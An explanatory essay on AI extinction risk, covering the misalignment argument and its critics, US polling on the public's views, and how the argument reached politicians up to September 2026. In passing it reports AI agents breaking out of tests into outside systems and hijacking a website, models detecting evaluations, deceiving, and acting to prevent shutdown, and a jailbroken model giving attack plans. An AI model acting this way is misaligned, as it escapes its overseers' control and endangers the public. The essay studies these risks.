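# What the public and politicians know of AI extinction risk, and whether educating powerful older politicians is worthwhile

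## What is the argument, and what does it mean for a politician to have heard it?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that AI causes human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. The worry is about as old as the computer. In 1951 Alan Turing supposed, for the sake of argument, that people could build thinking machines, and concluded that at some stage we should "expect the machines to take control" (reprinted in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025). This was a thought experiment for decades, but several very rich companies are now trying to build such machines. Some of their own staff warn that the machines could kill everyone, most visibly at the AI company Anthropic in September 2026.

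A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, which is why *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes the race as a collective action problem. A government can bind every company in its country at once, and a treaty can bind companies in several countries. So the people who could restrain AI development are mostly politicians, and many of them are older, meaning aged 70 or over. Do these older politicians know why some experts fear AI development, and if they don't, is telling them worth the effort?

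### The argument in four steps

Advocates put the case in many ways. One of the bluntest is MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats*. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that wants a worldwide ban on building the technology. Stripped down, the reasoning goes like this:

1. AI companies aim to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.
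2. Developers train goals into such a system and do not write them down, so it may end up pursuing goals that they did not intend. The name for this is misalignment.
3. Nobody can yet verify which goals a trained system has.
4. A misaligned superintelligence could resist correction. The result would be loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

In MIRI's version of the argument, extinction then follows almost by default, because a system pursuing nearly any goal can use more resources and would take them in ways that people could not survive. The system would not have to hate anyone to do this. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists the belief that only a conscious AI could pose a threat as a common misconception.

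### Objections and replies

Few people doubt that the companies are trying to build superintelligence, but some doubt that it is possible, or even a clear idea. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call it "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They see AI as a tool comparable to electricity, and expect its largest effects to take decades to arrive. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and denies that "artificial intelligence" has ever referred to a coherent set of technologies.

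A milder objection, that superintelligence is possible but remote, has become harder to defend. In July 2025, *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), from the Washington think tank Brookings, found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research as well as an ordinary human technician. But sixteen months later, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the independent evaluator METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July 2026 models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, though it accepted that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

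This news doesn't refute the most careful sceptics. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think people and organisations set the pace of change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for instance, but clinical trials still take years. They argue that many AI executives, and some of the industry's strongest critics, wrongly treat superintelligence as so powerful that such bottlenecks cease to matter. They would spend more on resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb shocks, and would treat alignment as one defence among several.

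An advocate of the four steps can reply that clinical trials slow down people who ask permission, which a system working against its developers would not do. The research that might produce such a system also happens inside the companies, not in hospitals or courts. Against this second point, Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers rejected research papers written by frontier agents. They also see a growing gap between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. This is decent evidence against an imminent runaway, but it could go out of date, and they plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

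On goals, Brookings insists that AI models are tools that do what people tell them. A related argument is that AI lacks the drives that would make it dangerous because it was designed, not evolved. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to analyze what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI risk, and found this argument among the main optimistic ones.

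The reply is that a tool can do what its makers rewarded and still not do what they meant. Brookings itself describes an agent that learned to collect points in a racing game by going in circles without finishing the race. In another experiment, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes, researchers trained an agent to fetch a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Writing the goal down would not solve the problem either. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that capable agents often exploit loopholes in an objective, whether programmers specify it in code or the system learns it from data. These experiments show that AI systems can pursue unintended goals, but not how much harm this could cause or whether it could lead to human extinction.

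Developers answer the worry about verification by pointing to their tests. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that severe, pervasive misalignment it has failed to notice in a model is very unlikely, based partly on assessments of how its models behave. But these assessments are informative only if models behave the same way outside them, and according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), models can now often detect when they are being tested. Anthropic lists this problem among its report's limitations.

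Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, checked that reasoning for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. This is a problem for the optimist, because the argument is about machines without those limits.

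The evidence for danger is not strong. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of eight worrying properties, including strategic deception and self-preservation, and rated loss of control "weakly plausible". The rating describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control, and covers only systems available up to mid-2025. Most of the experiments were too artificial to reveal much about real use, but realistic experiments on the most dangerous properties may be irresponsible. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a pause on giant AI experiments, so the modest rating does not come from someone hostile to the argument for AI risk.

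The usual explanation for why a machine would resist correction is instrumental convergence, the idea that whatever a system's final goal, it will do better at that goal if it keeps running, keeps the goal and gains resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of a superintelligence tasked with making paper clips, for which anyone trying to switch it off is an obstacle to making them. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) defends this reasoning as credible given current research but does not call it sound.

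Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks the danger is manageable. He expects AI to become more capable gradually and people to develop countermeasures, as they have for earlier technologies, with protective AI systems blocking hostile ones much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the other extreme, replies that people can recover from a hacked computer but not from extinction. In testimony to US senators, Hodan Omaar (2023), an analyst at a technology policy think tank, compared fears about AI to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole and destroy the Earth, which it did not. Omaar also conceded that policymakers cannot know which group of AI experts is right and need to contend with the possible risk anyway.

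The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes loss of control, where people could no longer just switch a system off, depend on whether the system is able to undermine control, whether it tends to do so, and whether its setting gives it the opportunity. People choose the setting, which is the best reason for hope, but they also make mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which the company's models got into real outside systems because a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. None of these incidents came near catastrophe. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI at the time posed no immediate risk of loss of control, partly because agents kept failing at long tasks, but agents have improved a good deal since then.

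Little of this disagreement is about values. LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable. In podcast debates about existential risk, Koçak and colleagues traced 40% of root disagreements to claims about causes and 26% to forecasts, compared with 19% to current facts and 11% to values. Podcast guests are an unusual sample, and language models classified the disagreements. But if the pattern holds more widely, a fact sheet can't settle the matter for a politician, because she has to judge between rival accounts of how a machine that hasn't been built would behave.

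### One sentence and one number

Most people who have met the idea have not met it as four steps. They have met a sentence or a number.

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco organisation, announced its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority ..." The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent scientists in the field; the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; and Ted Lieu, a member of the US Congress. The Center wanted to make it easier to voice such a concern in public. The statement's brevity helped many different people to sign, but it also meant leaving out the reasons. A politician could read the statement and believe it without being able to explain any step of the argument.

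P(doom) is a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* quotes Bengio's 2023 figure of 20% for a catastrophic outcome. It also cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, assuming that AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25% in 2025, and that Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at the company, put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10% in September 2026. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports extremes of 99% from Yampolskiy and effectively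 zero from LeCun.

These people are not all estimating the same thing. Things could go "really, really badly" without human extinction, and an estimate for the next ten years leaves out everything after that. Reasonable people can also reach very different estimates through moderate disagreements about each of the four steps, because the probabilities multiply. Someone who gives each step a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets about 66% for all four. At 70% a step the result is 24%, and at 40% it is under 3%.

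No single estimate of AI extinction risk is trustworthy. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks the practice as making up a number when the real considerations get too tangled. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, makes the serious point that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a track record of predicting one. Listeners may also take a figure more literally than the speaker meant it. Inside an AI laboratory, as Axios explains, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas almost nobody would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing.

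### Four levels, and one senator

Exposure means that a politician has heard the argument for existential risk from AI, which is a low bar. Hearing the claim, being able to restate the reasoning, accepting it, and acting on it are four separate achievements.

A hypothetical 76-year-old senator, Ellen Marsh, saw the 2023 statement and remembers a headline about Hubinger's 10%. When asked why AI might kill everyone, she says that terrorists will use it to design a virus. That danger is real, and many people include it in their p(doom), but it comes from people using AI as a powerful tool. She has heard the claim that AI might kill everyone, but none of the argument above.

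An advocate then gives Marsh a briefing, which is a private meeting, usually under an hour, where an advocate or expert explains the risk to a politician or staff. A week later she can explain to her husband why an AI's trained goals may differ from the intended ones and why passing a test proves less than it seems to. She understands the argument but still doesn't believe it. She remembers the black hole that never appeared, and she thinks LeCun's point about countermeasures is about right. More explaining may not persuade her, and it would be a mistake to call her ignorant.

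Or suppose Marsh is convinced. The advocate asks her to sign a public statement, and she says she will think about it. Her state wants a data centre, and her party's leaders favour race framing, which treats powerful AI mainly as something one's own country must build before a rival does. MIRI replies that superintelligence is not a national weapon and would kill the winner too. Marsh privately agrees, but she does not sign. She therefore lowers the advocate's signing rate, the share of briefed politicians who then publicly support the briefer's statement, as much as if she had not listened at all.

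People also skip levels. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those he had emailed, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only its name, although the argument's last step depends on it. And 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, so at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both statements about risk. Agreeing with such statements therefore doesn't reveal much about what a person believes.

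The mathematician Timothy Gowers acted on the argument before he accepted it. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) recalls that he had known for some time that very intelligent people were worried, but had given the question little thought. Then Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal and was leaving mathematical research partly out of fear of extinction, asked him to advise a new institute for AI safety. Gowers did not know how worried he ought to be, but he agreed because the stakes were high enough to make finding out worthwhile. A senator could co-sponsor a bill for the same reason, or merely because a trusted colleague asked. Her vote would count just as much, but she would have no answer ready if a lobbyist told her that someone can always turn the AI off.

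## How much has the public heard, and what does it believe?

In a recent poll, 27% of registered American voters thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two political issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026.

Among all voters, 27% thought extinction likely. A quarter of all voters thought so but left AI out of their top two, so only about 2% both expected extinction and ranked AI highly. That 2% is roughly a third of the people who ranked AI highly, which is not clearly more than the share among all voters. Rounding matters with numbers this small, but most voters who care intensely about AI seem to be thinking of something other than extinction.

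Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives. His view fits another result in the poll, that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI so far.

### Why the answers differ so much

Other pollsters have asked Americans about the end of humanity and got results from 9% to 78%. The table compares The Argument's result with a Yahoo News survey reported in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026); a Politico poll reported in Chinese by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026); Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026); and a survey by the research group Rethink Priorities (2023).

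| Source | When | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | 2,444 adults | Likelihood that AI causes extinction within 10 years, and within 50 | 9% and 22% "moderately likely" or more |
| SmarterArticles | October 2025 | 1,770 adults, polled by YouGov | Likelihood that AI will destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Jain | May to June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Likelihood that humanity goes extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
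| Sputnik | 13 to 15 September 2026 | Americans online, polled by Public First | Size of the risk that AI destroys humanity | 78% see some risk |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026 | Adults | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

Opinion has moved since 2023, but not enough to explain this spread, because two surveys from the same month also differed widely. YouGov asked about extinction from AI without a time limit, and 44% called it very or somewhat likely. Rethink Priorities set deadlines and let people answer "slightly likely", and got far lower figures.

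Asking whether extinction is "likely" can miss people who are worried about it. A voter who shared Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10% could honestly tell The Argument's pollsters that extinction was not likely, and would be counted among the 73% who seem unworried. But the risk doesn't have to be likely to justify restraining AI, only large enough to be worth preventing.

Public First's question suits that case better because it asked how large the risk is. The result still depends on how large a risk has to be to count. 78% saw at least a small risk, 63% saw at least a moderate one, and 17% thought the outcome nearly certain. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) led with the 63% figure and described it as about two-thirds.

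Quinnipiac asked about concern, which is vaguer. As Rethink Priorities pointed out, people who say they are very concerned may mean that the outcome is probable, that it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it. In Rethink Priorities' own survey, 72% of respondents worried little or not at all about AI in daily life. In the Yahoo survey, 85% of chatbot users found chatbots at least somewhat helpful, a result SmarterArticles emphasizes. People can use a helpful product and still fear what its makers will build next.

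All of these questions also bring up extinction before measuring what people already thought. When Rethink Priorities had respondents choose the most likely cause of human extinction from a list, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. Open-ended questions avoid this prompting. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), 1,087 adults answered such questions aloud in March and April. Concern was widespread there too, but general concern about AI covers much besides extinction.

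More of Quinnipiac's respondents worried about people using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing so (33%). The hypothetical Senator Marsh also thought of people first. A poll showing that most people worry about extinction therefore doesn't show that most worry about misalignment, because they may be thinking of human misuse. Still, most respondents in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) did worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

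### Support for a pause

Policy questions have the same problems, and their sponsors often hope for a particular answer. In June 2026 an advocacy group polled 1,007 likely voters for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), and 86% wanted a "guaranteed off switch" for the most powerful AI systems. Few people seem likely to refuse one when the wording includes no drawback. But Quinnipiac, a university pollster, also found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

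People are more divided over pauses and bans. In early September, the polling firm Data for Progress asked over 1,300 likely voters about a proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI development until a new regulator has set rules, and to ban superintelligence permanently. The progressive news site Common Dreams reports that 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it. Among Republicans, 63% supported it. The results came out the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the AI companies of gambling with people's lives, so that month's alarm cannot explain much of the support.

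Public First polled Americans the following week, when the warnings were being widely reported, and only 48% wanted a pause. Its question gave one reason for a pause, that AI systems are already advanced enough, and one against, that further development could bring benefits. The two proposals differed, but the wording probably explains much of the 20-point gap. Rethink Priorities had found a smaller wording effect in 2023, when 51% supported a pause under fairly neutral wording, compared with 58% to 61% under YouGov's versions. So about half of Americans favoured a pause in both polls that used fairly balanced questions, more than three years apart.

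Many people prefer slowing AI development to stopping it when a poll offers both options. When Quinnipiac gave respondents four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News also found more support for slowing AI than for stopping it.

Voters care less about staying ahead of other countries in AI than a politician might suppose. According to Sputnik, 43% in the Public First poll would accept the United States falling behind if that made AI safer, and 37% would take the risk to keep the lead. The split is close and many are undecided, so arguments for winning the race also appeal to some voters.

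In late September, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters about superintelligence, which it defined for them as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% expected people to keep little or no control over it. All these respondents are American, and voters in countries without leading AI companies may think differently.

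### Have people heard the argument?

People can call extinction likely without having heard why AI might cause it. They may be thinking of a film, or agreeing with an idea the pollster just suggested. Rethink Priorities worried that respondents might give "pseudo-opinions" because the subject was so new to most of them. To measure exposure directly, a pollster would ask whether people had heard the argument before the interview and what they remembered of it.

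*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey by Bryson Gillette for the Future of Life Institute, comes closer than most to measuring what the public knows, because it included a test. Between 29 September and 5 October 2025, the firm asked 2,000 adults which of 16 things AI could already do. About a quarter scored high and 15% scored low. Just under half knew that AI can deceive people, and fewer knew that it can act to prevent its own shutdown. The last step of the argument for existential risk concerns this kind of resistance, so most people seem to lack a fact that would help them follow it.

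The firm then gave everyone a description of superintelligence, which it called "Superhuman AI". It said that proponents expect enormous benefits, that critics warn of extreme risks, and that many researchers think AI could go from expert-level to superhuman within months or even weeks. After this description, 64% said that nobody should build such a system, or at least not before confirming that people could control it and make it safe. That included 30% who never wanted it built.

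Among high scorers, 79% considered possible human extinction a good reason not to build superintelligence, compared with 48% of low scorers. Teaching people about AI may make them worry, as advocates would like to conclude, but the high scorers were also richer and better educated, and the survey did not measure whether people's views changed after they were taught.

Older people did better than their self-assessments suggested. Over half of respondents aged 55 and over said they had only a basic understanding of AI, and younger people claimed to know more. Yet the older group made up 47% of the high scorers, more than their share of adults, while people aged 18 to 34 made up 36% of the low scorers. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) also found a gap between what people know about AI and what they think they know. Older politicians who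 say they don't understand computers may be no worse informed than more confident younger colleagues.

The over-55s were also overrepresented among people opposed to building superintelligence under current conditions, but only 14% of them expected anything to prevent it, compared with 28% of younger adults. In 2023 results from Rethink Priorities, older respondents were less likely to think that AI would surpass human intelligence or that it might cause extinction, yet the oldest group gave a pause the most support. This suggests that older people's caution doesn't come from accepting the argument for existential risk. They may simply distrust a fast-moving technology. If so, their distrust would be more useful to an advocate who needs a vote for caution than to one who wants the listener to understand the reasons for it.

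### What has changed since 2023

In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, or 46% in all. Concern then fell to 36% in late 2024, according to a YouGov poll of 1,110 adults reported by MarketingProfs. YouGov (2025) reports that concern rose again during 2025.

Much of the later growth in concern has been among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. Rutgers found a similar split over whether AI will act in the public interest. Between late 2024 and August 2026, confidence that it will fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. This may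 be because a Republican administration has backed the industry, but neither survey tests that explanation.

Strict regulation of AI still has support across party lines. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted it. But if fear of extinction becomes associated with Democrats, a conservative politician will find it harder to voice that fear, whatever her voters think of regulation.

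General unease about AI has barely changed in the same period. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that the share of people more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was 52% again in June 2026.

### Belief and priority

Voters will call AI important if a poll lets them call many issues important. *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) describes an October 2026 poll of 1,119 adults in which about 4 in 10 registered voters wanted new laws regulating AI to be a high priority for Congress. About as many wanted Congress to investigate the Trump administration, but about 8 in 10 gave high priority to the cost of living, and 7 in 10 to ending the war with Iran. When The Argument let respondents choose only two issues, AI's share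 was 6%. New AI laws could also be about jobs or children's chatbots, so not all of the 4 in 10 are asking for protection from extinction.

In the November midterms, most voters' top issue was something other than AI. The AP Voter Poll surveyed about 80,000 voters (PBS News, *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). About 4 in 10 named the economy as the most important issue and 3 in 10 named the state of democracy (PBS News, *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues*, 2026), leaving about 3 in 10 for all other issues.

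AI did matter in the election, but the issue was data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, and that big majorities opposed having one built in their community. Most opponents voted for Democrats. This fits Jain's view that people respond to what they can see, since data centres are much more visible than the risk of a misaligned superintelligence.

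Judging by these polls, voters would probably let a politician act on extinction risk, and few would punish her for ignoring it. This could change quickly. Jain compares AI to abortion, where polls had long shown that ending Roe v. Wade was unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only after it happened. In the same discussion, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that AI too would need a crisis before voters gave it priority. If AI progress is gradual and early accidents are small, as Yann LeCun expects, a politician can wait for such a crisis. If the first serious loss of control could be irreversible, she has to act before her voters ask her to, and for reasons other than the polls.

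## By what routes has the argument reached politicians?

Few voters press their representatives about AI extinction risk, so politicians have mostly heard of it from people who were already worried. Scientists and company founders were among the first to raise it with them, and could get meetings because of their standing.

### Meetings and hearings

In July 2017 Elon Musk told a gathering of American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization. A year later he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he had met President Barack Obama only to talk about AI, and that years of urging people to slow it down had been futile. A famous founder can get a meeting with politicians, but they then have little besides the founder himself to judge the argument by. Musk had co-founded OpenAI in 2015, so a sceptical governor could have asked why he was helping to build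 what he feared.

By 2023 senators were arranging the meetings themselves. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, set up the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group with three colleagues. That summer it held three briefings for senators, the last of which was the first classified session on AI for the whole Senate. A series of closed forums followed. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023) describes the September forum, where the three founders met senators. According to Fortune (2023), Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the organisers had barred the press and that her colleagues just sat there and asked no questions. Schumer replied that senators needed to hear from experts because the subject was so technical.

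Later forums took narrower subjects. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, gave senators five policy recommendations on 24 October in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (Tegmark, 2023). On 6 December the Senate held a forum on "doomsday scenarios", where Omaar compared fears about AI to fears about the Large Hadron Collider. Omaar also described three ways AI might destroy humanity: an accident in which a system behaves as nobody intended, deliberate misuse, and disruption of the wider world, such as an AI weakening deterrence by finding a rival's nuclear forces. The senators could therefore hear about misalignment and a reason to doubt it in the same session, which a lone advocate would be unlikely to offer.

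Fortune (2023) reported that Senator Todd Young, one of the organisers, was "frankly a little surprised" by how little his colleagues disagreed. He was talking about the role of government and the protection of workers, which people can agree on without having a view on extinction.

*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes a smaller House session on 16 April 2026. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, raised extinction himself, asking the panel whether the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded the think tank that Omaar represented in 2023, said he didn't think AI would kill us, but wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. Crane got only a few sentences in reply, and other members asked about fake pornography, chatbots handling government data, and how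 a district could attract AI firms.

### Briefings, demonstrations and staff

Advocates who aren't famous can email politicians' offices and ask for meetings. The campaign group ControlAI started doing this in Britain in December 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. It held over 160 meetings in sixteen months, and around half of the politicians who were not already supporters signed its statement after meeting with the group. These figures come from an assessment by lgonza and a co-author, who belong to a volunteer community that works with ControlAI and that ControlAI staff helped found. This route is slow, but it can reach backbenchers whom founders would not visit.

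Demonstrations let politicians see for themselves what AI models can do. On 22 April 2026, researchers from a Department of Homeland Security centre invited all House members to a closed session to try "jailbroken" AI models, which have been stripped of their safeguards. Nickel (2026), in *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI*, reports that the researchers had asked two models to plan an attack on Washington's celebrations of the country's 250th birthday. The model with safeguards refused, and the jailbroken one gave step-by-step instructions. Andrew Garbarino, chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds.

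Lawmakers don't need a technical background to understand this, but it teaches them about the danger from terrorists. It would have confirmed the hypothetical Senator Marsh's view that the danger comes from people, because a model that plans a kidnapping when told to doesn't illustrate misalignment. A real incident illustrates it better. That July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

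Fellowships reach politicians through their staff. The nonprofit Horizon places people with technical knowledge in congressional offices and federal agencies. A 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, lets nonprofits pay such fellows' salaries, as The New American, a conservative magazine, noted when relaying an October 2023 Politico investigation. The office therefore gets an expert for free. The fellow may spend a year explaining bills, drafting questions for hearings and advising on which visitors to take seriously, so this route could teach a politician far more than an hour's briefing. It is also the hardest route for outsiders to see, which is partly why it has drawn so much criticism.

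### Books, letters and resignations

Some advocates try to reach politicians through the public. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that presents the argument to general readers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Bay Area gathering on how to spread the message that rogue AI could wipe out humankind. One of the speakers, Jeffrey Ladish, had left Anthropic in 2022 to do research that could help policymakers understand how AI might evade human control. The effect of books and films on lawmakers is hard to trace, because lawmakers who change their minds seldom say what they had read or watched.

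ControlAI's British subscribers have sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which the group's allies estimate produced five to ten signatures on its statement, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. During Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, a climate campaign that began in 2005, about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion in support. Signing a motion commits an MP to little, and the Big Ask also had a coalition of more than 100 organisations and a subject every MP had heard of. Still, it suggests that letters can work in very large numbers, though few voters yet care enough about extinction to write.

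Employees of AI companies have a different advantage, which is that they see models before the public does and usually have something to lose by speaking. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to talk freely about the risk. Jan Leike left OpenAI a year later, complaining that safety had given way to "shiny products", and about 6.1 million people viewed his post. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic, warning that "the world is in peril", and his warning got about a million views in two days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, lists these cases and asks why none of them had the effect of Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026.

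### September 2026

Congress showed little interest in AI safety at the start of September. On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence and direct the United States to seek international agreements against it (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The next day Reuters revealed that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May and used it as a message board. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, observed that lawmakers were focused on other matters, and the Senate was not due back until 14 September.

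Coxon posted on X on the evening of Tuesday 8 September. He had spent three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that many executives use sensible-sounding language with the press but express their fear in private.

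Coxon's colleagues backed him within hours. Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of over 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports. A third researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

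By 15 September the post had 169 million views, according to the counter reproduced in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026). The political scientist Ian Bremmer replied that it was surprising to reach such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job". Coxon had actually been at Anthropic for about four months, in addition to his time at OpenAI. Bremmer was still partly right. Coxon and his colleagues were good witnesses to what people inside the companies believe, but people can sincerely believe in a danger and be wrong about it. Politicians could learn from the most widely shared quotations who was afraid, but very little about why.

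Fortune (2026) reported that Sanders's first response relied on AI developers' own admission of the danger. On Wednesday Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session of Congress. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister wanted a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models.

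Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that by Friday dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who had co-sponsored a bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems, instead asked for prudence and wrote that "we need AI to flourish". The senior Democrat on one House committee, speaking anonymously, thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who bring extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The same lawmaker supported a special committee on AI because it would be "a waste" for staff to learn the subject in depth if a committee could do it for them.

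This last remark suggests that a busy politician who hears a shocking claim may look for somebody else to find out whether it is true. That is bad news for advocates, who tend to imagine that the politician will want to know.

Over the weekend the heads of several AI companies seemed to agree on the need for regulation, but *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) found no such agreement among lawmakers. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN on Sunday that Congress should not "smother American innovation". On Monday President Donald Trump, who is 80, called the idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity a "HOAX". He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. This made him suspicious of their warnings, but it could equally suggest that they were sincere.

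On Tuesday 15 September Sanders and Steve Bannon, one of Trump's earliest advisers, were both on the programme of a Washington conference calling for limits on AI. CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon* (2026) presents the pairing as a sign that the issue appeals across parties. The same day Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill for a federal programme to assess AI systems. In their letter, quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they relied more on the agents' break-ins than on forecasts.

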